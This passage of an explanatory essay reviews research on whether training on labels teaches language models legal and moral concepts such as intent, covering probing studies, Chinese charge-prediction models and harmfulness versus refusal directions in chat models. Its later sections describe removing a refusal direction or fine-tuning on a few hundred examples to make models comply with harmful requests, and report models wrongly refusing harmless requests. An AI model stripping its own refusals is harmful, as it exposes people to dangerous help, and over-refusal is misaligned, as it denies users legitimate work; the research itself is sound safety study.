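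The theorem also poses a problem for the acquisition step because it puts few requirements on what the labels mean. A version of it holds even when every training example has its own arbitrary label, as if the developer had numbered the accounts and trained the network to report the number. If numbering would work as well, the network learns about intent because telling many accounts apart requires the variables on which they differ, not because a lawyer decided which accounts were thefts.

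### What the last layers lose

The theft example assumed that a network could throw away everything except the label. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, observed something very close to this. They trained image classifiers on seven datasets and kept going long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. In the last layer, they found a pattern they named neural collapse, which has four parts:

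1. The features of all training images in a class converge to a single point, the class mean.
2. Measured from their common centre, the class means become equally long and as far apart as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(C − 1).
3. The classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
4. The classifier ends up choosing whichever class mean is nearest.

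With two classes, the cosine between the means is −1, so they lie at opposite ends of a line. A theft classifier that collapsed completely would place every theft at one end and every other case at the other. The best guess at intent from its last layer would be right in exactly 75% of the example's cases.

Collapse is a matter of degree, though, and Papyan and colleagues measured it on training images from classes of equal size. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the features of new images may not collapse, and that in some settings more collapse on the training images was associated with worse performance on other tasks. Developers often fine-tune language models for only a few passes over the data, so the models' features may be far from fully collapsed.

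Features that fit the training labels better can be much less useful for other tasks. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained the same image network with nine different objectives on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then froze each network and fitted a linear classifier for a new task to its final features. The standard objective gave 77.0% accuracy on ImageNet and 60.3% on telling car models apart. An alternative called cosine softmax gave 77.9% on ImageNet but only 36.7% on cars. Every objective that improved on the standard one also pushed the classes further apart in the final features, apparently by reducing the variation within each class. A new task may depend on that variation even if the original labels do not.

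But the damage was mostly in the last third of the network. Earlier layers looked much the same whichever objective Kornblith and colleagues used. When they trained the whole network on cars instead of freezing it, networks from both objectives reached 91.3% accuracy. So even if a classifier's final layer no longer represents intent, an earlier layer might, and other tasks might still be able to use that representation.

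### One concept or several copies

Labels that identify both taking and intent still don't guarantee a single, reusable concept of intent. If a network learns four classes (theft, accidental taking, attempt and neither) and collapses completely, the class means form a regular tetrahedron, with a cosine of −1/3 between any two.

When the man takes something, intent separates "accidental taking" from "theft" along one edge of the tetrahedron. When he takes nothing, it separates "neither" from "attempt" along the opposite edge, which is perpendicular to the first. A probe trained to detect intent only on cases of taking would therefore give "neither" and "attempt" the same score. A probe trained on all four classes could detect intent perfectly, but a way of reading intent learned in only one of these contexts won't work in the other.

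Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out how this kind of alignment develops. They measure it by the cosine α between a concept's directions in two contexts, so that α = 1 means the concept has the same direction in both. For a simple two-layer linear network with two yes/no facts, they derived its value at the end of training:

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

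For intent, ν_x describes the inputs and ν_y describes the labels. Each is the part that depends on how the two facts combine divided by the part that depends on intent alone.

If the developer trains the network to answer "did he take it?" and "did he mean to steal?" separately, ν_y is 0 and α reaches 1. If the network has to pick one of the four classes instead, ν_y is 1 and α depends on the inputs. For example, inputs with an alignment of 0.6 have ν_x = 0.25, which gives α = (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 1/3. Both sets of labels identify both facts in every case, but only training on the separate questions guarantees a shared direction.

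Yang and colleagues also estimate how often a probe trained in one context fails in the other. The error rate is approximately Φ(−kα), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and k measures the distance between the two groups relative to the noise. For k = 2, the probe is wrong about 2% of the time when α is 1, 25% when α is 1/3 and 50% when α is 0.

The formula doesn't cover a lone theft label, because that breaks one of its symmetry assumptions. In networks with ReLU, a common nonlinear component, alignment also depends more on the inputs and less on the labels. The formula should not be used to estimate values for a real language model, but the effect of how the question is asked seems worth testing in one.

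A network can also split a concept into many unconnected pieces. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) calls this a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that separate mechanisms do the same job in different contexts, and "entangled" means that things that should be independent affect one another. A fractured theft classifier might detect intent one way for shoplifting and another way for embezzlement. If both mechanisms worked, it would label both crimes correctly, but improving one mechanism wouldn't improve the other.

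Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw a single picture. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an experiment that evolved images through a search with no fixed target. They trained another network by ordinary methods to draw the same skull, then displayed each neuron's activity as an image to see how each network built up the picture. The outputs were identical, but the evolved network was much more orderly inside. Adjusting the weights of orderly networks like this one also varied the underlying concepts far better than adjusting the weights of fractured ones.

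This shows that a network can produce correct outputs without a well-organised representation. The paper raises the possibility that large language models are also fractured, but only by analogy. Its network was also trained on one fixed target, which the multi-task results suggest is the least favourable condition for learning reusable concepts.

Some evidence suggests that extra tasks limit the number of ways a network can be organised. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained small networks on two-input logic gates, such as AND, and counted how many different accounts of the computation fitted each network. The count fell as the networks learned more gates at once, up to about four, with no clear change beyond that. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) found that training shared layers on several tasks seemed to encourage the network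 to separate the underlying variables. Neither result shows that a network learns the concepts a lawyer would choose.

### When the features already exist

Most of these theorems and experiments concern networks that learn their features from the labels. A pretrained language model may already have learned about intent from predicting text. When a man in a story walks out with the wrong umbrella, whether he then apologises or hides it depends largely on whether he meant to take it. Vafidis and colleagues point out that their theorem requires only that a network be competent at many tasks, however it became so, and pretraining could therefore qualify. Predicting how thousands of such stories continue is a more varied set of tasks than sorting them into harmful and harmless.

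Training on the theft label may then do little more than connect existing features to an output. Suppose the base model already has one direction for taking and one for intent, each with a value of 0 or 1. The developer adds an output with the score

z = 10a + 10i − 15

and converts it into a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The score is 5 for a theft, −5 when only one fact holds and −15 when neither does. The model therefore gives thefts a probability of 99.3% and everything else at most 0.7%. It has become an excellent theft classifier, and its concepts of taking and intent are exactly what they were before.

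Further training would have little effect on the network's features. The training signal that reaches the rest of the network is proportional to the error in the predicted probability. That error is 0.5 for an untrained output that gives every case 50%, but it is now below 0.01, so training does very little to build new features.

The theory of Yang and colleagues points the same way. In their linear network, the strength λ of a feature grows at the rate

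dλ/dt = 2γ λ λ_x λ_y / (1 + γλ)²

where λ_x and λ_y are the strengths of the same pattern in the inputs and labels, and γ is a constant. The rate contains λ itself, so existing features have a head start. With γ = 1, a feature of strength 0.1 grows about eight times as fast as one of strength 0.01, and a feature of strength zero never appears. A feature that has nothing to do with the labels has λ_y = 0 and doesn't change at all. But a linear network can't build a feature that isn't already a linear pattern in its input, and real language models can. The equation explains why training would strengthen existing features first, but it can't show that fine-tuning never creates new ones.

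How useful a network's learned features are for a new task seems to depend on the task. Kornblith and colleagues tested this with image networks trained on ImageNet. With the standard training objective, a linear classifier on frozen features identified pet breeds with 92.0% accuracy, and training the whole network raised this only to 93.1%. For car models, the same change raised accuracy from 60.3% to 91.3%. ImageNet labels distinguish many breeds of dog but only a few types of car, so the original features probably contained most of the information needed to identify pets and much less of the information needed for cars. The gain on cars may not come from wholly new features, since the extra training could have recovered details that earlier layers contained and the last layer had dropped.

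The same comparison would work for a language model. One could fit a linear readout to the frozen base model, fine-tune a copy on the same labels, and test both on unseen minimal pairs. If the two did equally well, the labels probably taught the model only what to output. If the fine-tuned copy did much better, training had at least made the relevant distinction easier to read. A useful version would also test for intent in cases where nobody takes anything, since the theft label doesn't depend on intent there.

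Classification training could make a concept such as intent less available than it was in the base model. This is most likely in a dedicated moderation model that only outputs one verdict, because its last layers don't need to preserve information about intent for any other task. A chatbot is more likely to keep that information because it also has to answer questions and continue stories. If a researcher found intent harder to read from the model after training, that would contradict the weak reading.

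Labels probably teach a model the most where ordinary text gives it little practice. Stories about people who mean to steal are common, so a harm label is unlikely to teach a large model much about intent to steal. The difference between theft and embezzlement often depends on whether the person already had lawful possession of the property. This distinction comes up less often, and a model can more easily ignore it when predicting the next word. A dataset that labels many criminal charges would give a model more practice at making such distinctions, since many charges share some elements and differ in others.

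## What models learn from predicting criminal charges and reading legal cases

Chinese courts publish large numbers of criminal judgments, which record the facts of each case and the charge. Researchers have trained models to predict the charge from the facts. Charges are far more varied labels than "harmful" and "harmless", so if labels can teach a model what makes up a crime, these should. *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2022) is the closest thing to a direct test of whether models acquire legal concepts by learning to classify.

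### The four elements of a crime

Nearly all criminal judges in China use the Four Elements Theory, under which an act is a crime only if it has a subject, an object, conduct and a mental state. The subject is whoever commits the crime, and the object is the person, property or interest it harms. Theft requires someone aged 16 or over to steal public or private property, either in a large amount or repeatedly, and to intend to possess it illegally. Someone who takes the wrong umbrella by mistake lacks the mental state, and one umbrella probably isn't a large amount of property.

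An and colleagues trained five models to predict charges. Three were older types of network, including a BiLSTM, which reads a text word by word in both directions. These three chose the right charge in 82% to 83% of cases. BERT, a 2018 language model that learned by filling in missing words, reached 90.4%. Lawformer, which had learned in a similar way from Chinese legal cases, reached 91.0%.

Two law graduates then read 685 cases and marked which elements, if any, each sentence concerned. The cases covered seven charges that people easily confuse, such as corruption and misappropriation of public funds. An and colleagues froze the models' weights and trained linear probes to predict these marks from the models' activity for each sentence. They also probed versions of BERT and Lawformer that had not been trained on charges.

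The table gives the probes' F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of sentences a probe flagged that had the element) with recall (the share of sentences with the element that it flagged). It leaves out forcible seizure because the published F1 score for BERT doesn't match the precision and recall printed beside it.

| Charge | Random guessing | BiLSTM trained on charges | BERT trained on charges | BERT before charge training |
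|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accident | 19.3 | 84.7 | 84.9 | 85.8 |
| Negligent homicide | 22.3 | 68.8 | 69.1 | 70.1 |
| Robbery | 26.9 | 60.4 | 60.0 | 63.8 |
| Misappropriation of funds | 22.6 | 70.4 | 70.0 | 74.6 |
| Misappropriation of public funds | 24.4 | 59.9 | 62.1 | 66.5 |
| Corruption | 25.5 | 62.8 | 62.0 | 67.0 |

Training on charges made the elements slightly harder to read from both BERT and Lawformer for all seven charges in the table. Some of the differences are under one point and could be noise, since each charge has only about 100 cases. But the acquisition step would lead us to expect the labels to make the elements easier to read, and there is no sign that they did.

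An and colleagues attribute Lawformer's errors to shortcuts. For example, a person can commit misappropriation of funds by taking a company's money for more than three months and not returning it before an investigation begins. Lawformer learned to associate "did not pay back the money" with this crime. It treated the phrase as evidence of the conduct the crime requires, even when the phrase referred only to a failure to repay after the investigation had begun, which isn't part of that conduct.

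A shortcut like this should mainly cause false alarms, which lower precision. This fits the results for corruption, where BERT's precision fell from 78.1% to 68.4% and its recall only from 58.7% to 56.7%. But for misappropriation of funds, the crime in An and colleagues' own example, recall fell more than precision in both BERT and Lawformer, so shortcuts are probably not the whole explanation. Training the models to predict charges may also have removed details that didn't affect the charge from their final layers, as Kornblith and colleagues found with image networks. The probes used only the models' final output, so earlier layers may still have contained those details.

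### What the BiLSTM had to start with

The BiLSTM is better evidence that models can learn legal concepts from charge labels. Probes on it scored far above random guessing for every charge, and about as well as probes on charge-trained BERT. If the BiLSTM had learned nothing about language before it was trained on the charges, it seems to have learned a lot from the labels.

However, random guessing is a weak baseline because it doesn't use the sentence at all. Even an untrained network passes on some information about which words it received, and a probe could learn from this that a word like "intended" signals a mental state. An and colleagues didn't probe an untrained BiLSTM, so we can't tell how much of the score came from training on charges.

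They also don't say whether the BiLSTM started with pretrained word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. They attribute the model to Luo, Feng and colleagues (2017). *Learning to Predict Charges for Criminal Cases with Legal Basis*, the 2017 paper, describes a similar network that started with word vectors trained on judgments, legal forums and an online encyclopedia. When Ravichander and colleagues probed for tense, they found that word vectors can make a large difference.

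Luo and colleagues' results suggest that such vectors might help most on text unlike the training data. They trained their network on 50,000 judgments and compared it with a classifier that used only word counts. On new judgments, the word-count classifier had an F1 score of 85.0, so a model can predict most charges without understanding what happened. The network scored 89.3. On 100 news reports about crimes, the word-count classifier's score fell to 57.3 and the network's to 70.9.

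Part of the reason is that journalists and courts use different words. Journalists use a Chinese word for "beat up" that seldom appears in judgments, where the usual word is closer to "hit". The network could associate the two words, but the word-count classifier couldn't. Luo and colleagues credit the network's design. But pretrained vectors already place words with similar uses close together, so the network may have had this association before it was trained on any charges.

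### Changing the facts of a case

An and colleagues also tested whether the models' predictions followed the law when the facts changed. They took 200 cases of forcible seizure (roughly, snatching) and added that the defendant was armed. This makes the crime robbery, because a weapon coerces the victim. In one version the weapon was a knife, and in the other it was a baton, which is much rarer in the data.

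BERT kept its original prediction in only 14.5% of cases when the defendant had the knife, but in 88% when the defendant had the baton. The two weapons are legally equivalent, so BERT seems to have learned to associate robbery with knives rather than with weapons in general. Lawformer showed the same pattern less strongly, at 48% for the knife and 84% for the baton. The BiLSTM kept its prediction in about 83% of cases with either weapon. Even the low figures may overstate how well the models did, because some of the changed predictions may not have been robbery.

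Another test used fatal traffic accidents, where the offence changes to negligent homicide if the road isn't open to public traffic. When An and colleagues wrote that the road was closed for construction, or that workers were repairing a sewer there, the five models kept their original prediction in 79.5% to 98% of cases.

These edits create minimal pairs, and the results are what we would expect from models that rely heavily on familiar phrases. The models had scored up to 91% on ordinary test cases, so it would have been hard to predict these results from their accuracy. But BERT is tiny by today's standards, so its errors on cases involving batons are weak evidence of what a current model would do.

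In a final test, An and colleagues deleted every sentence about one of the four elements. Under the Four Elements Theory, a model should then find the defendant innocent. BERT instead repeated its original charge in 92% of cases without the subject, 87% without the mental state, 83% without the object and 70% without the conduct. Lawformer assigned a higher probability to innocence after the deletions, but the increase was rarely large enough to change its answer.

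This failure is less convincing than the one with the baton. A description that doesn't mention the defendant's age gives no reason to think he is a child. If a man hides a phone under his coat and runs out of the shop, most readers will infer his intent without being told. A judge who requires proof can't rely on such guesses, but the models had little opportunity to learn this because the original dataset contained no innocent defendants. An and colleagues added 462, and about half of them went into the training set.

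The lack of innocent defendants probably also affected what the models learned about intent. If almost everyone who takes property in the training data means to steal it, a model can identify theft from the taking alone. Intent does matter for distinguishing some other charges. Luo and colleagues note that a fatal attack is intentional homicide if the attacker meant to kill and intentional injury if he meant only to hurt, and that their word-count classifier usually predicted intentional injury because it was the more common charge. Training on charge labels can therefore reward a model for representing whether an attacker meant to kill, while giving it almost no reason to represent whether someone meant to steal.

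### Legal facts in models without charge training

The original BERT had not been trained on charge labels, yet probes could find the elements of a crime in its activity. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for legally important facts in three more recent base models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B. They used a catalogue of 26 facts that matter in American trade secret disputes, such as the defendant knowing the information was confidential, obtaining it by deception, or bribing an employee of the plaintiff.

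Zhang and Ashley had a language model write several thousand short passages, nearly all about one of these facts, and had other models check the labels. A person who checked 220 passages agreed with 217 of the labels. They then trained a linear probe for each fact and scored it much as Herrnstein and colleagues scored their pigeons, by how often it ranks a passage with the fact above one without it. This measure is usually called the AUC, and guessing would again score 0.5.

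Every probe scored between 0.998 and 1.000 in every model at the best of three layers. Zhang and Ashley also tried single features from sparse autoencoders. At the middle layer, the best single feature for each fact averaged 0.944, 0.954 and 0.950 in the three models. Five features together scored about 0.99, while five random features scored 0.53 to 0.58.

The probes' near-perfect accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks that models learn legal concepts from text alone, because a classifier that counted words and pairs of adjacent words, without any language model, was also nearly perfect. The passages on each fact evidently used distinctive wording, so a probe could succeed by detecting that wording in the model's activity. The results therefore rule out very little about how the models represent the facts themselves.

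One of the features illustrates the problem. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best single predictor of two different facts: that someone could work out the secret by taking the product apart, and that the defendant had actually done so. It scored 0.951 on the latter. Suppose a feature responded equally to both, but separated them perfectly from everything else. Only about 3.5% of the negative examples for "the defendant did it" are about "someone could do it", so this feature would still score roughly

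1 − 0.035/2 ≈ 0.98

An AUC near 1 therefore doesn't rule out missing a distinction that matters to a court. Zhang and Ashley recommend testing on passages that change the legal facts but not the wording. For example, someone other than the plaintiff could take the security measures. Such tests would be much more informative. There seem to be few published probes for criminal intent or illegality in current models.

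### When the probe does the learning

A probe can also score highly because of what it learned from its own training examples. A more complicated probe can learn more from them, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the model.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label. "Cat" might always get label 12, whatever the sentence. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising which label goes with which word. They defined a probe's selectivity as

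selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. The two probes look equally good on the real task alone, but the neural network was much better at memorising.

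Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but the control task was harder on the second layer, so selectivity was higher there, at 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes do well on the first layer because they can more easily identify the word being processed, and many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs.

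A probe can have high selectivity without detecting a legal concept. For these concepts, the 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes too far when it says high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property. In the earlier dataset, 95% of theft accounts and 5% of lawful ones contain "stole", so a probe that detects only this word gets 95% right. With random labels, it gets about 50% of new accounts right. Its selectivity is therefore 45 points, even though the model's activity may contain nothing about theft beyond the word.

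Control tasks can show that a probe has memorised its labels, but not that it relies on a shortcut. Detecting a shortcut requires minimal pairs, or at least a comparison with a word-count classifier.

### Reading more law

Training on many legal documents might add legal concepts even if training on charge labels doesn't clearly do so. An and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between original BERT and Lawformer, a model specialised in law. Before either model was trained to predict charges, probes for the elements did about equally well on both. Lawformer was ahead by 1.3 points on misappropriation of funds and behind by 1.0 on misappropriation of public funds, and the difference on corruption was 0.1.

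*Impacts of Continued Legal Pre-Training and IFT on LLMs' Latent Representations* (Ho, 2024) compares Mistral 7B, a general language model, with two legal versions of it. SaulLM-7B-Base is Mistral 7B trained on a further 30 billion tokens, mainly of American, European and British law. SaulLM-7B-Instruct is SaulLM-7B-Base trained further to follow instructions, on data that included some examples of legal classification.

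Ho measured attention rather than using probes. Attention is the mechanism through which a model processing one word draws on others. In each of seven legal passages, he marked the words that expressed a legal concept and measured how much of the models' attention went to them. One passage described a theft of tools from a parked van. For the facts of that theft, and for several of the other concepts, the average share of attention in each layer rarely changed by more than one percentage point.

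Where attention did change, legal training mostly adjusted patterns that Mistral already had. In a passage about "notice of retrenchment" (redundancy), attention to "notice" and "of" changed, but attention to the pieces of "retrenchment" didn't. Ho concludes that legal training introduced no new attention structures that correspond to legal concepts.

With only seven passages, this evidence is suggestive at best. A model could also represent redundancy much better without attending more to the word. But together with the Lawformer comparison, the result gives some reason to doubt that training on legal texts adds much to what a model learns from general text. This is plausible because novels and newspapers contain many accounts of people stealing and being caught.

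### Moral concepts before and after later training

Researchers have studied moral concepts in recent models more than legal concepts. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* followed a small base model, OLMo-2 1B, through early training. The paper tested how well probes could distinguish sentences about harm, cheating, betrayal and similar matters from matched neutral sentences. Their average accuracy rose from 51% before training to 73% after 1,000 steps, 87% after 2,000 and 97% after 5,000. The model was learning only to predict text, so this improvement didn't require training it on moral labels.

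It is less clear what the model had learned. The probes distinguished moral sentences from neutral ones, which doesn't require knowing whether anyone did wrong. The directions for the six moral categories were also somewhat alike, with an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral properties such as tense and topic. This similarity could reflect a shared moral component, or it could reflect emotion, since betrayals tend to be more upsetting than what the neutral sentences describe. The study didn't test the two separately, and its test sets were small, with eight pairs for each category.

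*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) reports worse results on a harder test, predicting a ten-part profile of how people categorise situations morally. Even in the best model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a linear probe explained at most 26% of the variation overall, and 34% for harm and care, the easiest category. So it seems easy to read from a model that a text concerns morality, but much harder to read which moral considerations people would see in it and how strongly.

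*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* reports that results varied from layer to layer in similar ways in base models, instruction-tuned models and "safeguard" variants. This suggests that the training that turns base models into assistants didn't change the pattern much. That training is relevant to the acquisition step because it often includes learning to refuse harmful requests, but it also includes much else.

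*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions. It found that moral categories were separable in all seven base models and concluded that later training reorganizes this structure rather than introducing it. However, the threshold for "separable" was low (an AUC above 0.55), so a category could meet it in the base model and still become much easier to separate after training.

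A third comparison looked at attention heads, the units that carry out attention in each layer. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) measured how much each head contributed to the effect of moral content in seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The pattern across heads changed little between the base and tuned versions. The most important head in the base model was still the most important in three of the tuned models, and ranked between second and sixth in the other four. The total effect changed more, ranging from a fall of 48% in one small model to a rise of 20% in a larger one.

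But later training has a larger effect on some models. *Value Entanglement* (2026) examined whether models confuse moral goodness with other kinds, such as good grammar or good economic value. It found that moral and non-moral value were already correlated in the activity of base models. Instruction tuning made no significant difference to these correlations in the layers of interest in Qwen2.5 7B, but it did in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B. The change in Mistral-Small 24B was very large.

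These correlations affect how to interpret a "moral" direction in a model. If a sentence about a kind act and a sentence with correct grammar both score high on it, the direction partly represents approval in general. A harm classifier could use such a direction with some success, because people tend to disapprove of harm, but the direction would be a poor guide to whether an act was illegal.

### Information that a model doesn't use

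The earlier experiment on verb tense suggests that even a perfect probe for intent wouldn't show that a model uses intent. Ravichander and colleagues also ran an artificial experiment without pretrained vectors.

In one experiment, researchers trained networks to say whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, either "a" or "b". They then inserted the letter "c" at a random later position in half the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but probes could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this useless information. A large language model has plenty of room for facts that it never uses in a particular task, so finding a fact in the model is only weak evidence that the task required it.

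In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing a property from a model's activity and measuring how much worse the model then does its task. With BERT, they found that how well a probe could read a property wasn't correlated with how much the task depended on it. Probe accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to which concepts matter most to a task.

In An and colleagues' study, probes could identify sentences about the defendant's mental state from the internal representations of a BERT model trained to predict charges, yet deleting those sentences changed the predicted charge in only 13% of cases. BERT might not have used those sentences much, or it might have inferred intent from the remaining facts. To find out, researchers would have to remove or reverse the representation of intent inside the model while leaving the text unchanged. If BERT then stopped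 distinguishing intentional homicide from intentional injury, it must have used that representation to choose the charge.

Zhang and Ashley suggest similar experiments for trade secrets, suppressing or amplifying a feature to see whether the model's answers change. Researchers have already done this with directions for harmfulness in chatbots, where they can also check whether the model refuses.

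## Whether harmfulness is stored apart from the decision to refuse

Refusal training rewards a model for declining harmful requests. A model could earn that reward with an internal signal that means only "decline this". Such a signal would be little use to a model that comes across embezzlement while sorting a firm's accounts, because nobody has asked it for anything harmful. The model can reuse a judgement of harmfulness in other tasks only if it stores that judgement separately from its decision to refuse.

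In an influential 2024 paper, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controlled refusal in chat models. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests while leaving their other abilities largely intact, and adding such a direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. A direction can control refusal without representing harmfulness, though researchers often assumed that this one did both. Removing it could stop a model from refusing a request even if the model still represented that request as harmful.

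### Two places in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether three chat models (Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B) represent harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse. Chat software wraps each user message in a template that ends with fixed markers, which signal the start of the model's answer. The researchers read the models' activity at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the template. The models have processed the whole instruction by either point, but their refusals seemed to depend heavily on the closing markers, so the researchers suspected that the decision to refuse forms there.

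Most requests can't separate harmfulness from refusal, because chat models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore studied the models' mistakes, which were harmful requests they accepted and harmless ones they refused. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle" options, which is a trading strategy. The researchers averaged the activity h for correctly refused harmful requests and for correctly accepted harmless ones, then gave each mistake a score:

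s = cos(h, average for refused harmful) − cos(h, average for accepted harmless)

A positive score means that the mistake more closely resembles the refused harmful requests. At the end of the instruction, the mistakes mostly grouped by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model accepted scored positive, and harmless ones that it refused scored negative. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed, and the mistakes grouped by whether the model accepted or refused the request. In Llama 2, this reversal appeared only in the later layers.

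The phrasing of the requests could explain some of this. The wrongly refused requests came from XSTest, the set of safe prompts with alarming words, and the harmless average included other XSTest prompts that the model had accepted. XSTest prompts are often questions, whereas many of the harmful requests were commands. A wrongly refused question might be close to the harmless average because of its phrasing. If the first position reflected phrasing and the second reflected refusal, the results could look much the same without any representation of harm.

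### Steering with a difference of means

To find out what the activity does, Zhao and colleagues computed two directions, each by subtracting one average from another:

v_harm = average(harmful) − average(harmless), at the end of the instruction

v_refuse = average(refused) − average(accepted), at the end of the template

Suppose a model's activity consisted of two numbers, with an average of (4, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then v_harm would be (3, 0). Adding it to the activity for a harmless request, say (1.2, 0.8), gives (4.2, 0.8), which is close to the average for harmful requests.

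In Llama 2, v_harm and v_refuse had an average cosine of about 0.1, so they were nearly at right angles. Yet both could cause refusals. At the best layer for each, adding v_harm made Llama 3 refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding v_refuse made it refuse all of them. In the other two models, v_harm caused far fewer refusals than v_refuse. That would make sense if harmfulness is one of several inputs to the decision, while v_refuse is close to the decision itself. But since both directions cause refusals, they might simply be two refusal signals.

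### The inversion test

Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it require different answers. They told the model that a user wanted to do something harmless, such as "kill the lights" in a room, and asked it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Chatbots often begin with "Certainly" when they comply, while "No" sounds like a refusal. If steering makes the model judge the request harmful, it should therefore answer "Certainly", whereas if steering only makes it refuse, it should answer "No".

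Without steering, the model answered "No" to harmless requests and "Certainly" to harmful ones. For harmless requests, adding v_harm changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding v_refuse generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting v_harm changed the answer to "No", but subtracting v_refuse didn't.

Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they asked Qwen2 whether a prompt encouraged wrongdoing or conflicted with ethical standards. This is good evidence for the access step. The researchers computed v_harm from ordinary requests, without using any of these questions, yet it changed the answers to all of them. Answering a question about wrongdoing also differs from refusing, though not by much. The evidence would be stronger if v_harm also affected how a model sorted a firm's accounts.

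The comparison between the two directions is not entirely fair, because Zhao and colleagues added v_harm only to the tokens before the question, but added v_refuse to the whole prompt, including the closing markers, since it had little effect otherwise. The refusal direction therefore acted on the tokens just before the model's answer, and could have pushed the model directly towards "No". In another experiment, they computed harmful-minus-harmless directions at several positions and added each one only before the question. The direction from the end of the instruction changed the answers most in both Qwen2 and Llama 3, which makes it less likely that the difference in where v_harm and v_refuse were added explains the result.

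The test still can't rule out that v_refuse contains some information about harm, along with a stronger push towards "No". The access step doesn't depend on this. It requires v_harm to be more than a refusal signal, and a refusal signal shouldn't make a model output "Certainly".

### Different kinds of harm

Zhao and colleagues also computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for categories of harmful request, such as illegal activities, physical harm and adult content. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the equivalent figure for refusal directions was 0.89. The model seems to refuse different kinds of request in much the same way, but to represent their harmfulness more distinctly.

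They then tried to make Qwen2 judge hateful and violent requests harmless by subtracting different harmfulness directions. At the best layer, the direction for hateful and violent requests and the direction for adult content both worked every time. The direction for political campaigning worked only 32% of the time, and a direction averaged over all the categories worked 52% of the time.

Training on a single harmful-or-harmless label does little to make a network keep such categories apart, so the model probably learned the distinctions elsewhere. They may not all be distinctions between kinds of harm. Subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for hateful ones leaves a direction that reflects the subject of hate as well as its wrongness. Likewise, a separate direction for "illegal activities" doesn't show that a model has a concept of illegality, because the requests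 in that category may just be about similar things. Testing for a legal concept would require pairs of nearly identical requests, one lawful and one unlawful.

### What a few hundred examples change

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, training should be able to change one without the other. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 50 and 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept other harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores for these requests barely changed, regardless of the number of examples.

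The refusal direction also survived fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues recomputed it from harmless requests and the harmful ones that the model now accepted. Adding it to harmless requests still caused high rates of refusal, though its effect weakened slightly with more fine-tuning examples. So the harmfulness signal isn't unusually durable. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples seems to change how a model uses its signals more than it changes the signals themselves.

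This may be a problem for the acquisition step. If training can remove refusals without changing how a model represents harm, perhaps it can also add them without changing that representation. Zhao and colleagues raise this question and mention a 2023 hypothesis from Zhou and colleagues that models gain most of their knowledge in pretraining. But companies usually use far more than 400 examples in safety training, so a small experiment that weakens refusal is only indirect evidence about how refusal training works.

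### A detector made from the signal

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness score into a detector called Latent Guard. It averages the score over all layers and labels a request harmful if the result is positive. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to set the averages. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a dedicated moderation model that Meta trained on many labelled examples. The table gives each detector's percentage accuracy on the requests that the chat model itself had handled wrongly.

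| Chat model | Harmless but refused: Latent Guard | Harmless but refused: Llama Guard 3 | Harmful but accepted: Latent Guard | Harmful but accepted: Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100.0 | 84.4 | 93.9 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3 | 78.5 | 50.0 | 59.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2 | 91.6 | 50.0 | 54.6 | 59.4 |

Llama 2 refused every one of the harmless requests in that column, even though all of them were harmless by its own harmfulness score. On prompts designed to get past the models' safeguards, Latent Guard did at least as well as Llama Guard in seven of nine comparisons. Some of these prompts, particularly ones that used persuasion, lowered the harmfulness score, so a model's judgement of harm can be wrong too.

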